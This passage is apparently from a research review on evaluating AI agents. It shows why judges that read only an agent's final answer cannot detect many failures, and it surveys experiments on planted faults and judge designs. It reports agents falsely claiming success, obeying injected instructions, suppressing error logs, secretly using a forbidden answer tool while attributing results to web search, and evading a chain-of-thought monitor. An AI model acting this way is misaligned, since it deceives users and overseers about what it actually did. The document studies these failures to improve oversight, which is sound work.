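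Newer models also claim success after most of their failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on 618 AppWorld tasks, in a clean version and a version with up to four added problems. The problems were a message from someone the user knows asking the agent to change the task (such as by setting a different password), an error that didn't say whether the action had gone through, an instruction hidden in a record, and a request to use an app that the task didn't need.

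On average, agents claimed success in 81% of failed runs in the clean version and 88% in the version with problems. These averages hide the fact that strong models fail much less often. The last two columns below combine each model's success rate with its rate of false claims to estimate how often "done" was wrong. They assume that every successful run ended with a claim of success, so the real shares could be higher:

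| Model | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, with problems | "Done" was false, clean | "Done" was false, with problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 2% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% | 7% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 81.8% | 31.8% | 9% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 33.1% | 14.2% | 66% | 85% |

Claude Fable 5.1's claims of success were almost always true in the clean version, but about two in five were false in the version with added problems. To judge such a claim, a user would need to know which version the agent had faced, and can't tell that from the word "done".

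Some of the false claims came from agents that had followed instructions from someone other than the user. In about half of the runs where an agent read a message asking it to change the task, it did what the message asked and reported success. When the task is to set a new password, a checker can catch this mistake from the text only if the agent's answer names the password, so that the checker can compare it with the one the user chose.

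Lia and Dipta based these rates on a program that compares the agent's final message with the state of the apps. They had two language models review the program's other failure labels, but not its labels for false claims of success. The program that decides whether a task succeeded can also miss mistakes. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment went through but returned an error. On one attempt, the agent checked its payments and moved on to the next person. On another, it sent the money again, so the first coworker received $400. Both attempts passed all eleven requirements because the program checked who had been paid and that each payment was $200, but not whether anyone had been paid twice.

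## Why some failures cannot be seen in the text

As the subscription example showed, a false "done" can read exactly like a true one. A short proof shows that when this happens, no answer-only checker can tell the two apart, however capable it is. A second calculation gives the best score such a checker could reach when the text does contain some clues.

### Two runs that end in the same text

Let x be everything an answer-only checker reads, and let f(x) be the probability that it flags x. The value of f(x) is 0 or 1 if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, and between 0 and 1 if its verdict varies across attempts.

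Each pair consists of a faulty run with text x and its fault-free original with text x₀. Paired discrimination is the average of f(x) − f(x₀) over all pairs. If the fault leaves the text unchanged, x and x₀ are the same, so the difference is zero. If this holds for every pair, the average is also zero.

The proof assumes only that the verdict depends on the text alone, so it applies equally to a frontier model, a panel of experts and a coin toss. A checker that flags 60% of these faulty runs will also flag 60% of the originals. Mohammadi makes this argument for judges that read only the request and the reply. The verdicts on a single pair can differ by chance, as they did for 1 of 200 such pairs in one of Mohammadi's support-desk tests, but the difference is equally likely to go either way.

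Usually only some faults leave the text unchanged. If their share is q, they contribute nothing to the average, and the rest contribute at most 1 each:

Δ = q × 0 + (1 − q) × Δ_changed ≤ 1 − q

Here Δ_changed is the paired discrimination on faults that do change the text. If a company plants 100 faults in its subscription agent and 70 leave the text unchanged, an answer-only checker can score at most 0.30, and only if it flags all 30 of the other faults and none of their originals. In Mohammadi's testbed, 200 of the 300 planted faults leave the text unchanged, so the limit over all 300 is one third.

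The share q depends on which faults the experimenter plants and on what the agent has to report. For example, if the agent had to quote the provider's confirmation number, more failed cancellations would change the text.

The 1 − q limit is often too high, because a fault can change the text without making it look wrong. When the agent misread $18.49 as $15.49, its answer differed from the correct one, but a reader who sees only one of the answers can't tell whether its price is right. Outside a planted test, there may also be no matching original to compare it with. To cover these cases, the calculation has to compare all faulty runs with all sound ones.

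### The ceiling for ordinary runs

Suppose an agent handles refunds and its final answers come in three kinds. It gives a plain confirmation with the amount, a hedged one ("the refund should have gone through"), or a confirmation that leaves out the amount. These shares are invented:

| Final answer | Sound runs | Faulty runs | Faulty minus sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
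| Hedged | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Amount missing | 5% | 25% | +20 points |

A checker that flags only answers with a missing amount has a recall of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a difference of 0.20. If it flags hedged answers too, the rates rise to 0.40 and 0.20, and the difference is still 0.20. If it flags everything, both rates are 1 and the difference is zero.

No other rule does better. Let P(x) be the share of faulty runs that end in text x, and S(x) the share of sound runs that do. Then:

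recall − false-alarm rate = Σ f(x) × [P(x) − S(x)]

Since f(x) must lie between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the checker flags every text that is more common among faulty runs and no text that is more common among sound ones. The result is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers:

TV = Σ max(0, P(x) − S(x)) = ½ Σ |P(x) − S(x)|

For the refund agent, this is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20.

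Matching runs by their text gives the same number. Out of 100 faulty and 100 sound runs, we can form 80 pairs of one faulty and one sound run with the same kind of answer: 60 plain, 15 hedged and 5 with a missing amount. No answer-only checker can do better than chance on these pairs. In the other 20 pairs, the faulty run has a missing amount and the sound run has a plain answer, so the checker can get all of them right. The ceiling is therefore 1 − 0.80, which is the 1 − q limit.

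A ceiling of 0.20 leaves many failures undetected. Among 2,000 runs with a 5% fault rate, the missing-amount rule would flag 25 of the 100 faulty runs and 95 of the 1,900 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The best possible ranking puts answers with missing amounts first, hedged answers second and plain answers last, and its AUROC is only about 0.62.

A stronger judge can't exceed the ceiling, because it only applies a different f to the same texts. The same is true of a judge that reasons for longer or takes the majority of several verdicts. These methods may bring a poor judge closer to the ceiling, but they don't change how often faulty and sound runs produce the same text.

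The ceiling of 0.20 in the example is correct only if answers of the same kind don't differ in any other way related to the fault. If plain answers tended to use "processed" in faulty runs and "refunded" in sound ones, a judge could use that difference too, and the true ceiling would be higher. The calculation therefore has to use the whole text. Grouping answers into a few kinds can hide differences between faulty and sound runs but can't create them, so an estimate based on groups may be too low.

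### What the ceiling leaves out

The proofs do not cover a checker that can search the web, call tools or look at the environment state, because its verdict no longer depends on the text alone. Even a user who reads only the reply may know something about the run that isn't in the text, such as that they own a second bank card or that the music provider emailed them that morning.

The ceiling can also reflect clues that have nothing to do with whether a claim is justified. A missing refund amount is a useful clue only because this agent, on these tasks, leaves out the amount more often when something has gone wrong. The word-counting classifiers that Advani trained on closing messages used such habits, and they did worse on other kinds of task and on newer runs. The two sets of shares describe one agent over one period, and an update to the agent can change both.

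A judge that was not given this agent's earlier runs has no information about such a habit, so it may perform well below the ceiling.

### Faults that never reach the output

Software testers know the same problem from mutation testing, in which they plant a small fault in a program to see whether their tests detect it. Suppose a program calculates a price and prints whether it is above $10, and the planted fault adds $1 to every price. When the price should be $15, the program calculates $16 but still prints "yes". The error has not propagated to the output, so a test that checks only the output passes.

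Strong mutation testing counts a fault as caught only if the output changes. Weak mutation testing, which Mohammadi traces to a 1982 paper by William Howden, instead compares the values inside the program just after the fault, where $16 would differ from $15. A checker that sees only the answer is like the strong test, and one that has the trace is closer to the weak test. In Mohammadi's example, an agent refunds the correct amount without making the required eligibility check. The list of tool calls shows that the check is missing, but the reply is the same as for a proper refund.

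If a fault doesn't propagate for one input, a software tester can try another, and a price of $9.50 would expose the extra dollar. A user who has only an agent's finished answer about one cancelled plan has no second input to try.

Some faults are properties of the output, so the evidence for them is always there. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It models whatever the monitor looks for as a function of the final output, and possibly of the prompt. One of its examples is code that bypasses its unit tests. The evidence is in the code, so a good enough reader could find it there, though a weak monitor may miss it.

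Whether the music provider ended the user's plan is not a function of the assistant's reply, so this model doesn't apply to it. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's predictions only if the reasoning carries information about the output. Their proof is sound when the property being monitored is a function of the output, but false success doesn't meet that condition. Suppose an agent always ends with "done", while its reasoning mentions an error whenever a cancellation fails. The reasoning carries no information about the output, which never varies, yet a monitor could detect every failure by reading it.

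### When the verdict becomes a reward

A developer can use a checker's verdicts both to accept or reject an agent's answers and to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to score well with the second. If the people saw only part of what happened, training rewards the agent for how that part looked.

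Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. They compare policies, which are ways of choosing actions. The true value J of a policy is the average value of the runs it produces. Its apparent value J_obs is the average value that evaluators would assign from what they can see. For each run, the overestimation error is the amount by which evaluators overrate it, or zero if they don't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. With E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors:

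J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that evaluators overrate it more and it looks better to them. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, meaning that the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. The paper compares such an agent to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving that last week's work got done. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

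One of the paper's examples shows both problems. An agent has to install a software package, and evaluators see only a log. A working installation is worth 5 points and a failed one costs 1. By default, the log records only errors, so it stays empty if the installation works, but also if the agent never tries. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success, which evaluators would rather not read. The table assumes that the long log costs 1 point and that installations work 80% of the time. A sceptical evaluator thinks an empty log means success with a probability of 40%, and a trusting one puts it at 80%:

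| What the agent does | True value | Looks to a sceptical evaluator | Looks to a trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, logs only errors | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Installs, writes a long log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The best policy is to install the package and log only errors, but neither evaluator rewards it most. The agent learns to write long logs (overjustification) when the evaluator is sceptical. With the trusting evaluator, it learns to skip the installation (deceptive inflation), because doing nothing always leaves an empty log, while a real attempt sometimes produces a visible error.

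Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of the two problems must occur whenever no truly optimal policy looks best. The proof follows from the equation above. Compared with a truly optimal policy, the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

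Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify this result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the evaluators' errors as it loses in true value. In the table, skipping the installation loses 3.8 points of true value. The trusting evaluator overrates skipping by 4.0 and underrates the quiet installation by 0.8, so skipping gains 4.8 points from these errors, more than the 3.8 it loses.

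Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* similarly counts a run as deceptive if the final report passes an evaluation that the full record of the run fails.

Suspicion reduces the incentive to hide failures but may not remove it. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a failed installation costs 5 points if the error appears in the log. The agent can suppress the error message, and a hidden failure costs 5 + r. An evaluator who sees no message thinks there was a hidden failure with probability p, and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, which costs nothing. Silence therefore appears to cost p(5 + r), and hiding the error pays off when:

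p(5 + r) < 5, or p < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent gains from hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. In simulations, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where this formula predicts.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would value each policy correctly on average. For example, if they knew that the agent never installs anything, they would give an empty log no credit. Real evaluators don't know this, so Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the training calculation. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulations. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback can't show how much evaluators would mind the suppression.

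An answer-only judge gives an agent even more room to hide a failure than these examples do. In Lang and colleagues' model, the observations come from the environment, but an agent writes its own final answer. If the reward depends only on the text, the highest-scoring text earns the same reward whether or not the cancellation succeeded, so the agent gains nothing by making the cancellation work.

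Training can also remove the clues that a checker relies on. Suppose the developer of the refund agent penalises answers with a missing amount, and the agent learns to state an amount every time. If those answers all become plain confirmations, then plain confirmations make up 85% of sound runs (80% + 5%) and 85% of faulty runs (60% + 25%). Hedged answers make up the other 15% of both. The ceiling drops from 0.20 to zero, although just as many refunds fail.

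### Training experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small models from 2023. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program. They could read the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is hard to read in three minutes.

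Training made people approve more outputs, although the models became hardly any more accurate. The last two columns cover cases that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
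| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and even its incorrect code often passed every test the evaluators came up with.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment's code and found that in the story task, the model that gave the rewards was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It was in effect an answer-only judge, which could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it against the story. The model in training got only the start of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In a rerun with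 the original set-up, the model in training ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

For the general-preference reward only, Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with roughly 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that feedback can in principle reward misleading people. The original paper's first author told them that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

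The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the reward model the information it needs. They are more relevant to an agent rewarded by a judge that reads only its final answer, because that judge also lacks the evidence. But the rerun without the story can't isolate the effect of the judge's missing information, because the model being trained didn't have the story either.

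Li and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2026. They trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching. The agents also had a tool that gave them the correct answers, which they weren't allowed to use. Training rewarded success on the task and did not penalise use of the tool:

| Model | Used the forbidden tool, before | Used the forbidden tool, after | Right answers without it, before | Right answers without it, after |
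|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

A judge that checked only whether the answers were correct would have seen a large improvement. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained agents also presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search. Mixing in general training on helpfulness and safety did not change how often they used the tool, which stayed at 99.8% or higher.

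Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% on all three of their tasks, but their results support this only for the search task. In the shopping task, forbidden tool calls fell from between 1.4 and 5.2 per run to about one, although almost no run succeeded without them. In the role-playing task, which tested whether agents would admit to a mistake or a hidden motive, deception rose slightly for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. The researchers deliberately put the shortcut in the search task, so its result shows how strongly a reward of this kind can encourage hidden rule-breaking, but not how often this happens in products.

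More text doesn't necessarily help the judge if the agent writes it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on difficult maths problems with a flawed reward that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the model's reasoning during training and penalised signs of cheating. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a negative number anyway. Adding a reward for reasoning that was more informative about the final answer reduced this behaviour. An agent can't rewrite a tool's output if the system running the agent records that output directly.

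## Experiments comparing answer-only judges with judges that see more

No answer-only judge can detect a fault that leaves the text unchanged, but the proofs don't show how often such faults occur or how well real judges use the available clues. To find out, researchers give judges the same runs with different amounts of evidence. Mohammadi did this with a simulated support desk, and Sanayei and colleagues used longer runs by a personal assistant.

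### A support desk with planted faults

In Mohammadi's test, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Under a written procedure, it must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the order is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case to a person if no refund is due, and tell the customer only what the records support. Nothing enforces this procedure. Like a real payment system, the refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility.

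A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. To make a faulty run, a program changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, so every tool result still came from the simulated shop. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs this way, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024, judged all 400 runs in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it read the request and the reply, with a warning that missing evidence is no sign of failure. As a step-checking judge, it read every step and had to compare each one with the procedure. In the table, Δ is paired discrimination:

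| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only recall | Reply-only Δ | Step-checking recall | Step-checking Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0.34 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asks for the policy of an invented product code | No | 0.34 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 0.74 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 0.76 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
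| Stops before refunding or passing on the case | Yes | 1.00 | +0.66 | 0.96 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.50 | +0.16 | 0.18 | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, while the step-checking judge flagged none. On the first four faults, the reply-only judge flagged the fault-free originals as often as the faulty runs, so its recall of 34% to 76% doesn't show that it detected the faults.

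The judge's recall varied between faults because it tended to flag replies about refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct replies that announced a refund and 10 of the 16 about orders that the shop had already refunded, but none of the other 50. An agent can refund the wrong amount or skip the eligibility check before a refund only in cases where the test expects a refund. Recall was therefore higher for these two faults than for the other two that also leave the reply unchanged.

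Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same model with the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves it. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge read the same text. Paired discrimination was still zero.

The judge did better when the fault changed the reply. An agent that stops early tells the customer, "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which doesn't settle a refund request. The judge flagged all 50 of these replies, but it also flagged 17 of the originals, so its score is +0.66. When the fault was an invented promise, it flagged 25 replies and 17 originals. In two cases, adding the promise made the judge accept a reply it had flagged before.

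Mohammadi could compare 251 of the faulty runs with their originals, and the reply differed in 100 of these pairs. By the 1 − q limit, no reply-only judge could score above 100/251, or 0.398. The reply-only judge tested scored 0.163, so a better judge reading the same replies could have scored at most about two and a half times as high. The step-checking judge scored 0.829.

The reply-only judge's recall was 84% for damaging faults, meaning those that led to the wrong refund or no resolution, and 45% for other faults. But more than half of its flags on damaging faults were on runs whose reply hadn't changed. The paired scores were +0.39 for damaging faults and +0.05 for the others, and both came entirely from early stops and invented promises. Since every early stop was damaging and no invented promise counted as damaging, the test can't show whether the judge responded to the damage or early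 stops were just easier to spot.

### Separating the evidence from the instructions

The two judges differed both in what they read and in what their instructions asked for, so either could explain the gap. In the later session, Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations, this time with the original of every faulty run. The last three columns show paired discrimination:

| What the judge read | Instruction | False-alarm rate | Reply unchanged | Early stop | Invented promise |
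|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.23 | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 0.16 | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

When the judge couldn't see the agent's steps, changing its instruction made no real difference to how often it caught faults that left the reply unchanged. The −0.01 comes from a single pair on which the verdict varied by chance. When the judge could see the steps, the instruction mattered a good deal. The judge told to assess only the reply still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. But it missed 44 of the 50 repeated lookups and 18 of the 50 invented product codes, all of which the judge told to check the steps caught.

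The customer still got the right outcome in all 62 of those missed runs, so a judge told to assess the reply had some reason to pass them. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the company cares about the procedure itself. When a study gives one judge both more evidence and stricter instructions than another, the extra evidence may not explain the whole gap between their results.

### Judges that read the steps but don't check the reply

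The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although its prompt allowed the agent to assert only what the records support. Each promise was one of four sentences. The judge flagged the sentence about a €10 voucher in all 8 runs that included it. It flagged the other three, about a replacement on its way, a courier collection and a cancelled subscription, in only 1 of 42 runs.

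In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled "the subscription linked to this order". No subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The judge apparently read the invented sentences. Its written reasoning discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 misses, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its verdict, but putting the evidence in the prompt clearly didn't make the model check the reply against it. Mohammadi didn't test a judge whose only job was to make that check.

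Taking a majority of three verdicts didn't help either. It raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to 30 and still missed 42 invented promises, 32 of them unanimously. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also read every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 0.99, but it flagged every correct run too, so its paired discrimination was about zero.

A program with eight fixed rules did better than the small judge and took almost no time. It caught every example of four of the faults with no false alarms, but it missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise, because none of its rules required the policy lookup or checked the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the steps to follow the script's order. It caught all 50 repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed.

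### Runs without a script

Planted faults show what a judge can detect but not how often an agent makes each mistake. Mohammadi therefore had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund cases itself, then labeled the runs using the fixed rules and a check of the outcome. These checks flagged 13 runs as faulty, all of which had stopped before completing the task.

The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge caught 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. Recall minus the false-alarm rate was 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge. With only 13 faulty runs, that gap is too small to rank them.

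In all seven runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent an answer that sounded like a resolution. The four runs that the judge flagged but the rules passed all contained a repeated call, which the rules can't detect as a fault, so some of those flags may have been correct.

These runs also show how much the planted test depends on its mix of faults. Two-thirds of the planted faults left the reply unchanged, partly because Mohammadi's program kept the original reply. As a result, in 75 of the faulty runs the agent refunded more than the authorised amount but the reply still gives the authorised amount. The real agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies, so an excessive refund would normally change the reply. A reply-only judge still wouldn't know which amount was correct, but the proof of zero discrimination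 would no longer apply directly.

The zero scores follow from the proof, but Mohammadi's other results come from two small models and one support desk. The result on invented promises is based on four sentences. Current frontier models may be much better at checking a reply against the steps.

### Personal-assistant runs with human labels

Sanayei and colleagues tested stronger judges on longer runs. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 100 open-ended requests, such as preparing a morning briefing, typically making about 20 tool calls per run. Each run had a list of requirements, with 2,586 across all runs. A requirement might be that a savings goal in the user's records is $20,000, or that the agent consulted a certain bank account before reporting a total. Two people with access to the whole run marked each requirement as met or unmet, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. About 30% of the requirements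 were unmet.

Five automated judges then marked the same requirements. The researchers built one of them, Sauron, and took the other four from earlier work. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. Recall is the share of unmet requirements that a judge marked as unmet, and a false alarm is a requirement that was met but that the judge marked as unmet. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's error counts:

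| Judge | What it could inspect besides the request and response | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Environment state and trace | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.52 | $235 |
| Sauron | Environment state and trace | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Environment state | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.92 | $388 |
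| Archipelago | Changes in the environment state | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 | $2,058 |

The response-only judge, Autorubric, mostly erred by rejecting work that the agent had done. It marked 557 met requirements as unmet and accepted 131 unmet ones. This makes sense if the judge tends to reject whatever it can't confirm. For example, it can't confirm the savings goal in the user's records from a reply such as "Done—report updated".

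More evidence didn't always help. Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect the environment state and the trace, but it scored lower than the judge that read only the response. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for programming tasks, so it may have checked the wrong evidence.

Using a better model did little to improve the response-only judge. Its F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 across eight underlying models, while Sauron's ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Sauron with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.91 and cost $7.80 in total. The response-only judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more expensive model, scored 0.65 and cost almost ten times as much. In these runs, a company with a fixed budget would do better giving a cheap model the evidence than having an expensive one read only the response.

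The response-only judge scored higher on requirements about what the agent did along the way (an F1 of 0.77) than on those about the result (0.61). The judge can see some actions in the response or infer them from it. But F1 also tends to rise with the share of unmet requirements, so the two figures are comparable only if that share was similar in both groups.

### Correct details that look invented

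A judge can reject good answers even more often when its instructions treat unfamiliar details as errors. *NEIGHBOR* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up documents and account records for residents of housing communities. A human expert and an automated judge scored the same 350 answers, 50 from each of seven versions of the assistant. The judge's average scores were within 0.42 points of the expert's on a ten-point scale for the three versions without tools, but between 0.99 and 1.95 points lower than the expert's for the four with tools.

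The judge and the expert both had a reference answer for each question, so this was not purely an answer-only check. The judge's instructions treated any specific detail missing from the reference as invented, while the expert's instructions allowed such details unless they contradicted the reference. For one question about fees, three versions gave the same rates per square metre, which the reference answer left out. The expert gave each of these answers 8 out of 10 for avoiding invented content, and the judge gave each a 2 or 3.

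The expert and the judge had the same material, so the paper attributes the gap to their different rules. The expert's rule isn't safe either, since accepting details just because nothing contradicts them could let invented ones through. The choice of rule still affected the ranking, as the expert put the full system first while the judge preferred a version that could read documents but not account records.

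### Paired faults in the assistant's runs

Sanayei and colleagues also made 637 pairs of faulty and fault-free runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. In one kind, they deleted a successful tool call from the trace. In another, they added a message to an outside recipient that the user had never asked for. The judge had to decide whether one statement about each version was true, such as that a certain call had succeeded. The researchers then gave two of the judges the full trace to see how much it helped:

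| Judge | Evidence besides the response | Faults detected | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.17 | $0.02 |
| Autorubric | Trace | 0.84 | 0.13 | +0.71 | $0.26 |
| Gandalf | Environment state | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.09 | $0.67 |
| Gandalf | Environment state and trace | 0.74 | 0.07 | +0.67 | $0.99 |
| Sauron | Environment state and trace | 0.97 | 0.02 | +0.95 | $0.21 |

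With the trace, Autorubric went from worse than useless to fairly good as a judge, but it cost 13 times as much. Sauron cost less than Autorubric with the trace, although it read more text in total. About 80% of Sauron's input came from a cache, compared with 13% of Autorubric's, and providers usually charge less for cached text.

The score of −0.17 seems to conflict with the proof that an invisible fault gives a score of zero. Part of the gap comes from pairs in which an outside service fails but the agent makes the right attempt. The correct verdict is "met" for both versions, so a judge that always returns "unmet" scores −1 on these pairs instead of zero. These pairs could lower the average by at most 0.08. The rest of the gap must come mainly from pairs in which the edit changed the response or the requirement, and therefore the judge's input.

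Judges did especially badly when the agent's report conflicted with the environment state. In one kind of pair, the researchers changed a value in the state but not the agent's report of it. Autorubric with the trace scored −0.94, so it almost always accepted the conflicting version and rejected the consistent one. In another kind, a tool reported saving a value that wasn't in the state, and Autorubric scored −0.20. Sauron scored +0.90 on the first kind and +1.00 on the second.

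Sanayei and colleagues conclude that the other judges missed the conflicts, but missing every conflict would give a score of zero. Autorubric couldn't inspect the state, so a score as low as −0.94 means that something else in its input differed between the two versions. The paper's description of the edits doesn't make clear what differed, so the score is weak evidence that traces mislead judges. Gandalf's result is more informative because it scored −0.27 and −0.10 despite having the state as well as the trace.

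Archipelago, which compares the environment before and after the run, scored +0.55 and +1.00 on the same conflicts. But it averaged only +0.08 over all 13 kinds of fault, many of which leave evidence only in the trace. A judge can therefore do well on one kind of failure but lack the evidence to detect another.

### How far to trust the winning system

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, wrote the planted faults and ran the comparison. They fixed Sauron's prompts before the tests, but they had developed it on other runs from the same collection. The four rival judges mostly used their default settings. All of the assistant's runs came from one agent, so Sauron's lead may be smaller elsewhere. These concerns apply less to the comparison of Autorubric with and without the trace, because both versions used the same judge and instructions.

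On a smaller test set, removing Sauron's access to the trace lowered its F1 by 0.15. Removing the step that checks each finding against its source lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Access to the trace therefore mattered more than the extra checking, although that test set contained an unusually large share of faults in the agent's actions.

Real errors were harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, 148 traces in which people had marked the agents' errors, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol found 73% of the marked locations in general-assistant tasks and 43% in programming tasks. It gave both the right location and the right type of error for 44% and 10%, respectively. It did better than two other judges on both kinds of task. TRAIL provides no environment state, which may partly explain why its errors were harder to find than planted ones.

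### Correct answers from faulty processes

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. A refund agent that never checks eligibility will correctly refund eligible customers, but it will also refund ineligible ones. *Beyond the Final Answer*, an ICML paper, found that agents with similar accuracy could differ widely in reasoning quality.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in the airline and shop tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Tau-bench also judges success mainly by results such as the final state of the database. The researchers added conditions on how the agent reached those results, including that it follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately and claim only actions it had taken. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found that between 27% and 78% of the successes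 broke at least one condition.

The effect was larger when an agent had to succeed on the same task four times in a row. Under the benchmark's own rules, the models did this on 18% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model and the domain. With the added conditions, the range fell to 2% to 24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

GPT-5 judged whether each run met the conditions, using the policy, the correct outcome and the full transcript. It was also one of the three agents being tested. Any false alarms it raised as judge would inflate the share of faulty successes. The researchers analysed 131 cases by hand and found different patterns for each model. For example, 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations involved breaking or misdescribing policy. The researchers also found problems in the benchmark, including tasks that ruled out legitimate approaches and simulated customers whose behaviour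 led to accidental successes.

An answer-only judge might still catch some of these violations. One condition is that the agent answers every question from the customer, which a reader can check from the conversation. A reader who also had the company's policy could find some of the false statements about it. Checking only the final database would miss these errors, because what the agent says to a customer doesn't change the database.

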